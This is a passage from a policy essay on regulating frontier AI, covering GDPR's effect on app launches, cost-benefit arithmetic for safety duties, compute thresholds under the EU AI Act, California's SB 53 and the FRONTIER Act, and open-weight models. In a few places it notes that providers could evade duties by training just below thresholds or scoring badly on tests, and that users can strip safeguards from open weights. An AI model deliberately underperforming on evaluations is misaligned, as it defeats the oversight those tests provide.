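The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, looks like a closer comparison. It covers software, applies to foreign companies that handle Europeans' data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of revenue, whichever is higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2 percent.

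Janßen and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a law that halves the number of attempts also removes many future successes. Consistent with this, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from the app market. That figure does not account for better privacy, although apps did become less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend.

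It is hard to know how much of this the GDPR caused. The law applied almost everywhere, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. Google also began a large purge of low-quality apps in December 2017, and the number of apps in the store peaked around then, months before the law took effect. Google may have removed some of the missing apps.

The researchers' survey of 650 German app developers avoids that problem, because they asked developers about their own decisions. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The answers are self-reported, and the survey missed developers who had left the business. Still, they are good evidence that the law drove out some apps, even if the true share was well below a third.

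A hobbyist with a flashlight app had to comply with the GDPR if the app collected personal data. The heaviest duties on foundation models apply to a few companies with enormous budgets, so they are unlikely to make a third of frontier models disappear. The study is more relevant to the alternative, regulating everyone who builds on a model. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted the AI Act to focus on applications. Thousands of small firms build these without knowing whether they will succeed. If the losses from the GDPR are a guide, regulating applications could harm innovation more than binding the providers would.

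A provider that doesn't know what a duty requires may also pay for useless precautions or abandon a harmless product, losses that compliance budgets tend to leave out. In the survey, 36 percent of the German developers said they did not know enough about the law's details, and one reported withdrawing several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Lekas made a similar complaint about SB 53, which he called "untethered to measurable standards".

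In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Waiting for usable standards is sensible if they arrive, but the delay harms job applicants whom biased programs reject in the meantime. The EU did not postpone the duties on foundation model providers.

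### Rules that prompt innovation

In 1995 the management scholar Michael Porter and his colleague Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to innovate, and that the savings could cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it. Pollution is often wasted raw material, so a factory that has to reduce its emissions may find a cheaper process. Aghion and colleagues cite this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, as a contrast with their own findings.

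Economists distinguish a weak version of the claim that regulation spurs innovation, in which rules prompt some innovation, from a strong one, in which companies also end up better off. In a 1997 study of American manufacturing, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but found little evidence that they obtained more patents. This gives some support to the weak version and none to the strong one. Supporters of the strong version also have to explain why companies would overlook profitable innovations until a regulator made them look.

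At least one piece of AI safety work has paid off commercially. Training models on human ratings of their answers came partly from safety research, and it helped turn text predictors into useful chatbots. But companies adopted it without any legal duty, because better chatbots were easier to sell. A law is more likely to prompt useful work that no single company would profit from, such as tests that all providers can share or better ways to monitor agents.

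A rule can also help by making customers less wary. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* describes research finding that the GDPR raised app makers' costs but also increased demand for foreign apps, which users had hesitated to trust with their data. A hospital might likewise buy a discharge-letter program sooner if it knew the model's provider had to test the model and disclose its faults. A duty to document a model, which even the German AI Association wanted, costs the provider money but could increase innovation among firms that build on the model.

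None of this shows that the duties will produce enough innovation to offset their cost. The environmental studies concern factories with measurable emissions, and a model's safety is much harder to measure. A provider under pressure to pass a bad test might work on passing it rather than on making its model safer.

### When a $50 million duty pays for itself

A duty that reduces innovation a little may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a duty costs C a year and reduces the yearly chance of an accident by Δp, and the accident would cause harm H. The duty prevents Δp × H of harm in an average year, so it breaks even when Δp = C ÷ H.

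If a duty cost the whole industry $50 million a year, or about $4 million for each of a dozen frontier developers, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 5 percentage points, for example from 12 percent to 7 percent, to be worth the cost. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a cut of 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, would be enough.

Whether a duty could achieve that depends on how likely the accident was to begin with. The table gives the share of accidents that the same $50 million duty would have to prevent:

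| Yearly chance without the duty | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | Cannot break even | 5% |
| 0.1% | Cannot break even | 50% |
| 0.01% | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

If a $100 billion catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a fairly ineffective duty is worth having, but if the chance is 0.01 percent, even a perfect duty costs more than it saves by this calculation. A duty that also prevents smaller accidents doesn't need to reduce the risk of large ones as much. If it saved $20 million a year by preventing break-ins like those of 2026, the required reduction in the annual chance of a $1 billion accident would fall from 5 percentage points to 3.

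Nobody knows which row of the table is correct, and experience will not tell us soon, because a reduction of 0.05 percentage points amounts to one fewer catastrophe in 2,000 years. The calculation is more useful for working out what people must believe to hold their position. Someone who rejects the $50 million duty as too expensive has to think that $100 billion catastrophes are very unlikely, that the duty would prevent hardly any of them, or that its real cost is much higher than $50 million.

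The last of these is the best reply, because the $50 million leaves out forgone benefits. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the old one, and the duty delays it by a week. The users lose about $192 million. Adding the $50 million for compliance brings the total cost to $242 million, almost five times as much as before. To justify that cost, the duty would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.24 percentage points, or the chance of a $1 billion accident by an implausible 24 points. The innovation objection is much stronger against duties that delay a release than against those that require a report. It also applies to products that nobody builds, whose value is even harder to estimate than the risk.

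The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to favor binding duties. A legislature can repeal a useless duty and lose only a few years' costs, but it cannot bring back people who have died. It is therefore worth giving something up to keep the choice open while researchers learn more about the danger. Some lost innovation may also be permanent, if the people who would have started a company have gone into other work, but others can usually try the idea later.

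Putting a price on mass deaths creates another difficulty, because almost any duty could then pass a cost-benefit test. American agencies value each death they prevent at roughly $13 million, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of harm. A $50 million duty would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of that catastrophe by about one in 260,000, and no evidence could distinguish an effect that small from zero. Supporters should therefore have to explain how their duty would prevent the catastrophe, not just cite the size of the harm.

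Comparing costs and benefits works worst for ethical use. If the discharge-letter program wrote worse letters for patients from one ethnic group, an economist could estimate the cost of the extra hospital visits and compare it with the cost of fixing the model. But few people would accept the discrimination if the fix cost slightly more. The patients have a claim to equal treatment even when the harm to them is valued at less than the fix. Cost still matters, because a provider cannot spend without limit to remove every difference between groups.

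## Should duties grow with the size of the model?

A duty that costs a leading provider almost nothing can ruin a small one, whose model is usually less dangerous. Lawmakers therefore reserve the heaviest duties for only some providers. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so the EU and the three American states use training compute as a stand-in and apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set number of operations.

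*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the main reasons for tying duties to the amount of compute used in training. A company decides how much compute to use before it starts, so a law can require precautions while training is still under way. Tying duties to what a model can do would be more direct, but companies often learn that only after they have trained the model, or even after they have released it. By then a thief may have copied it.

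Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, at least when the difference in compute is large. According to Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. And a high compute threshold spares small firms. Belfield expected oversight of the largest training runs to apply to five to ten companies, each of which could manage such a run only once or twice a year.

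*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much hardware and electricity. But the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that companies report, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them.

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute, and he concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or new ways of spreading training across many sites changed that.

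### Six operations per parameter per token

A provider can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their providers count only the parameters in use.

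Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the growth of AI, lists the same figures in its database.

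| Line | What happens above it | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU) | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | Above | Above |
| 10^25 (EU) | The Act presumes systemic risk | Below | Above |
| 10^26 (US states) | The model counts as a frontier model | Below | Below |

The lowest compute threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It is a rule of thumb and applies only to models that generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its provider used 10^24 FLOP to train it. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but favours it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a small firm can calculate itself.

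The American threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have kept the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

A provider chooses the number of parameters and training tokens, so it can keep a model just below a compute threshold. It could train a 70-billion-parameter model on almost 24 trillion tokens and stay below 10^25 FLOP. The French firms that stopped growing at 49 employees suggest that some providers would do this. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be hardly less capable than one trained with 10^25, but it would reach the public without the testing.

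### Contesting the EU's presumption

The EU's 10^25 threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. A provider whose training run produced an unusually weak model for its compute might have a good case.

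If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it tells the provider of its decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider that stopped its safety work while waiting for an answer would risk breaching them.

The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission move a smaller model into the stricter category if the model is as capable as the leading ones or has as much impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new evidence.

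*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins and was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The main obstacle is that the Commission would first have to accept ESM3 as a general-purpose model. The low compute matters less, since the power exists for such cases. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model that can only forecast the weather, and a company could argue that a model limited to proteins should be excluded too. Biden's order avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

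### Algorithmic progress

The same amount of compute produces a better model each year because researchers find more efficient ways to train. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held for three years, a provider could use about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that had been trained with 10^25 FLOP, and would fall far below the systemic-risk threshold.

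The estimate is uncertain, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others. But there is also evidence that providers with similar compute get different results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

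### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. This can be very cheap because the developer doesn't have to repeat the work that made the teacher good.

In January 2025 the Chinese provider DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. One was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It was much better at mathematics than the original, and in DeepSeek's tests it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Alibaba had trained the original on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would have added 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, increasing the measure that the law uses by only about 0.02 percent.

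The AI Act counts computation spent on generating training data. That includes the computation used to run the teacher to produce the examples, which would be small here too, but apparently not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold would cover a serious commercial effort but not one as cheap as DeepSeek's.

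Distillation is only a partial way around a size threshold, because a distilled model usually performs worse than its teacher on tasks its training examples don't cover. The teacher's provider may also be above the threshold, and a duty to watch for customers who collect outputs on a huge scale would deal with part of the problem. That duty would not help if the teacher's weights were public.

### Computation at the time of use

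A user can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^100). This works only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded, but an attacker can tell by checking whether the attack got in.

Using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the model has 70 billion parameters and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the 100 attempts use about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is a tiny fraction of training compute, and none of the laws counts it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative,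 but a gap of that size would put a model with frontier abilities below both the American and EU thresholds.

Lawmakers could directly regulate computation at the time of use, for example by requiring companies that host models to monitor for dangerous patterns. Ansari examines 20 such measures and finds that the commercial building blocks for 15 of them already exist. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls inside it.

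### Hooker, and Heim and Koessler

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10^23, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also objected that the thresholds don't account for improvements developers make to a model after training.

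Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the most suitable measure currently available for an initial filter, because regulators can get it early and outsiders can check it. They agree that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only to decide which models should be subject to notification and testing. They would then use the test results to decide what the provider has to fix.

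The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since neither thinks that compute measures danger. Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. If testing costs €1 million a model, testing only those 20 finds four of the five dangerous models for €20 million, instead of the €100 million needed to test all 100. That is a good bargain, which supports Heim and Koessler. But if distillation and better algorithms spread until the same threshold catches only one of the five, testing will still cost €20 million and miss the other four.

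Their defence works better for models that the threshold wrongly includes than for those it wrongly leaves out. A harmless model above the threshold will pass its tests, at the loss of some time and money for its provider, while a dangerous model below it may never be tested. The Commission can designate smaller models, which helps, but only after somebody notices them.

### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

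The same dispute arose over SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

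The first objection, that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, implies that SB 1047 covered too few providers. The second, that risk depends on the setting, implies that the state should regulate hospitals and employers rather than providers, which was roughly the position of France, Germany and Italy in 2023. The second objection is also weak when applied to the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its provider sells it for a harmless use.

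A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The best defence of this apparent change of mind is that SB 53 requires much less of providers, so applying it to the wrong ones does less damage. But it gives no better protection against a small, dangerous model, because the threshold is the same.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom commissioned after the veto, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They recommend that lawmakers plan in advance for changing a threshold's value, and for replacing the measure it uses if that measure stops working. SB 53 partly follows this advice. It requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

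### Which way should the EU's line move?

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly as companies spend more on training. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated were above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast is very uncertain, ranging from 61 models by 2030 in its cautious scenario to 528 in its aggressive one.

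These counts depend on estimates because many companies do not publish the figures. Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose true compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. An outsider using the same method could accuse a provider of evading a duty it did not have.

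France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold, to ease the burden on their own firms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. France has a clear interest in a higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large, made by a French company, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, barely over the current threshold.

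Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. The official text of July 2026 keeps it at 10^25, although the Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That would exclude most of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Of the 25 models for which the list gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26.

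Raising the compute threshold makes sense if it is meant to identify the most advanced models, and the Act defines systemic risk in terms of those models. Leading models exceed a fixed threshold by more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train them has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 50 times the EU's threshold.

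But if the purpose is to catch models that can do a certain amount of harm, the threshold should, if anything, go down. A model that can help someone start an epidemic is no less dangerous because a rival's model has become better at it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would perform about as well as one trained with 4 × 10^26 in 2024, but a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the older one.

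The Commission could justify raising the threshold on practical grounds, since its AI Office cannot study hundreds of models closely. But it would still need staff to look for dangerous models below the new threshold and designate them individually.

### What else a law could measure

Providers' own safety frameworks mostly use tested capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that trigger stronger security and controls on release. Capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but knowing whether the duty applies requires a good test. A small firm would have to pay for testing just to learn that it was exempt. A provider that wanted to stay exempt could also test half-heartedly, and changing the prompt format alone can alter the result.

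| Measure | When the provider knows it | What it tracks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Broad capability | Efficient and distilled models, and longer use |
| Tested capability | During training at the earliest | The dangerous ability itself | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | How many people a flaw can affect | Accidents in the laboratory |
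| Revenue | After sales begin | Ability to pay for compliance | Rich companies with nothing to sell yet |
| Spending on development | As the money goes out | The scale of the work, and ability to pay | Cheap models with dangerous abilities |

For many duties of ethical use, the number of users is the most relevant measure. A small model that ranks two million job applicants can do more unfair damage than an enormous one used by a few physicists. Under the AI Act's annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But duties based on user numbers would not have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, in which one of the models had not yet been released.

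Revenue and spending help keep the burden proportionate, since a company with large sales can afford an audit. But they are poor evidence of danger because they describe the company rather than the model, so lawmakers usually combine them with compute. SB 53 does this by applying its framework duty only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

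### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most elaborate attempt to scale duties is Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress ends without doing so. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

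| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on new models; incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly audit of compliance with it; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
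| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

Revenue and spending are totals for the past 36 months and include affiliates. The compute total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 by calling the last part of its training a modification.

Besides their dollar amounts, the upper tiers differ significantly in what outside reviewers check. A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, although the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements. A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports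 the bill, compares this to the difference between checking that a student answered the essay question and judging whether the argument is sound.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is a sensible aim, but it is very hard to certify that a model meets it. Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

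Another danger is that developers, who choose their own verifiers, will choose lenient ones. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, but competition could also reward leniency. To discourage this, the bill allows a verifier's licence to be revoked if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to act on.

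The bill also gives the government an emergency power, across all three tiers, to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary of Commerce finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order can take effect on a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

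This power comes closer to approval before release than anything else in these American laws and bills, but a developer may release its model without asking, and the government has to show why it should stop. The power therefore hinders innovation much less than licensing every model would, since it has no effect on developers when no one uses it. It works only if the government learns of the danger in time, which is why the bill requires verifiers to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer below the top tier has no verifier, so the government would have to rely on incident reports, the developer's own risk reports or a whistleblower.

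King nevertheless finds two faults in the thresholds. The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute line but not lower it. If better algorithms allowed a company to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the official could not lower the line to cover it. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk. King would let the official move the line in either direction, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on a set of official benchmarks. The benchmarks would cover some distilled models that fall below the compute line, although a company might then have a reason to make its model score badly.

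The other fault is that the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and still fall outside both the top tier and the middle tier, which requires more than $50 million in revenue. King proposes that either revenue or spending should be enough for the top tier. Spending alone might be simpler. A company that can find $10 billion for AI development can afford a verifier, wherever the money came from.

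The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion in spending could cross into the middle tier by hiring more safety testers. Few companies will be close enough to the threshold for this to matter, but Congress could exclude that spending.

### Four providers under three sets of rules

Four invented companies show how much the choice of measure matters. The first distilled a strong model from a rival's, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP in all. It has $30 million in revenue and has spent $100 million on AI. The second is a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its revenue was $100 million last year and $150 million over three years, and it has spent $2 billion. The third is a research venture that offers its 3 × 10^26 FLOP model free to the public. It has no revenue and has spent $12 billion. The fourth is a market leader with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model,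 $20 billion in revenue last year, and $50 billion in spending over three years. All four offer their models in the EU and in California.

| Provider | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distiller | Basic duties: documentation, copyright policy, training summary | None | None |
| Start-up | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency and incident reports | Large: adds a framework and a yearly audit |
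| Research venture | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency and incident reports | Lowest tier: transparency and incident reports |
| Market leader | Systemic-risk duties | Adds a published safety framework | Very large: adds a licensed verifier |

The EU treats the last three alike because it considers only their models. The start-up must therefore meet the same duties as a company with 200 times its revenue, although the Commission can take a provider's size into account when applying them. The rules in the two American columns are lighter for the start-up, but the FRONTIER Act requires more of it than of the research venture, which has spent six times as much and trained a larger model.

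The research venture would move up to the middle tier once it had made $50 million in sales, and to the top tier only after $5 billion. Its model could be just as dangerous before the first sale. Under SB 53, it could also fail to report an incident without being fined under the main penalty clause.

The distiller has the fewest duties under all three sets of rules, which is probably right for most such firms. If its model proved as capable as the start-up's at something dangerous, only the Commission could do much about it, by designating the model. California would have to change its law, and even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not apply, because a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is not a frontier model under the Act.

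## What should be asked of small providers, open-weight models and modified models?

The distiller with $30 million in revenue has few duties because the company and its training run are small. That is fine if its model is fairly harmless, but a small firm can have a dangerous one. Such a firm can also publish the weights, after which nobody controls the model, or alter a model that another company has already tested. Compute and revenue are poor guides to danger in all these cases.

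### Relief for small firms

The EU mostly makes its rules easier for small firms to follow instead of exempting them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover below €150 million. These companies may use simplified technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, they also get capped fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision.

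All this helps the dozen people who make the discharge-letter program more than it helps a small model provider. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces the Act's general article on fines, which limits a small firm's fine to a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A product maker with €10 million in turnover that gave a regulator misleading information would risk 1 percent of its turnover, or €100,000, instead of €7.5 million. But the European Commission fines model providers under a different article, where the higher figure applies. If the same firm misled the Commission about a model, it would risk €15 million, or one and a half times its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would hardly demand that much.

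The American texts instead excuse firms by revenue, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold. The usual argument is that a duty a small firm cannot afford may put it out of business. Larger firms may also have caused most of the harm that worried the legislature.

The argument against excusing small providers is that the risk to the victim is the same. A patient who takes a dose fabricated by a model is hurt just as badly if the provider has twelve employees. Negligence law generally ignores the defendant's wealth, so a driver who can't afford repairs still needs working brakes. A small firm is also less able to pay compensation, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. If a government excuses the firm from taking precautions, victims may be neither protected from harm nor compensated for it.

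How much weight each argument deserves depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one answer in a million injures somebody. A provider whose model gives a million answers a year causes one injury, and a provider whose model gives a billion causes a thousand, so it makes sense for regulators to spend most of their time on the larger provider. That reasoning fails for a model that can help someone start an epidemic, because a single user could start one.

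Ability to pay is therefore a good reason to simplify a small firm's paperwork, but not to let it release a model that a large company would have to withhold. If the firm can't afford the precautions its model needs, it can sell a less dangerous model, or the government can pay for some of the testing. British and American government institutes have already jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese provider Moonshot, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block offensive tasks. Similar public testing could show a small provider whether its model is dangerous enough for the heavier duties to matter.

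### After the weights are public

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can correct its mistakes. Once it has published the weights, it mostly can't:

| Precaution | Model on the provider's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | The provider can see requests | The provider sees nothing |
| Stop a dangerous user | Close the account | Not possible |
| Fix a flaw | One update reaches every customer | Users may keep the old copy |
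| Keep safeguards in place | The provider controls the filters | Users can remove filters and retrain the model |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Delete the official download; other copies remain |

The Commission's power to order a recall is weak for open-weight models. It could make a provider take down the download page, but the provider could not delete the copies already on other people's computers.

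Very large models leave some control with whoever owns the hardware. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most people would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which could look for signs of misuse. Such monitoring would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware, and smaller open models can run without a cloud company.

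Openness has benefits. A hospital can run an open model in its own building, so patient records never leave. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack. Other companies can also host an open model when its developer runs short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

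Most of these benefits do not depend on a model's most dangerous abilities. Software can draft discharge letters, for example, without being able to break into computers. Defensive security work is the exception, because finding flaws to repair takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some providers of open models from part of its paperwork. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they need not keep the technical file for regulators or write documentation for downstream developers. Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

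The conditions are strict. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. The provider may sell optional support, and it may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate. But if users must provide personal data to get the model, the Commission treats that much like a price, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

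The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Its rationale is that an open model is already transparent, so documentation adds less. That reasoning cannot excuse a provider from evaluating a dangerous model, because published weights alone do not reveal what the model can do. Publication also removes most ways to limit damage later, which is a reason to ask more of the provider beforehand.

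Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost certainly be outside the exemption. Moonshot's announcement does not give the training compute, but the model uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual formula it would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained the much smaller Llama 3 on nearly that many in 2024. The licence could also disqualify the model, because *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes its predecessor's licence as restrictive. Although the weights are on Hugging Face, the guidelines would treat Moonshot as the provider because it developed and uploaded the model.

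### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

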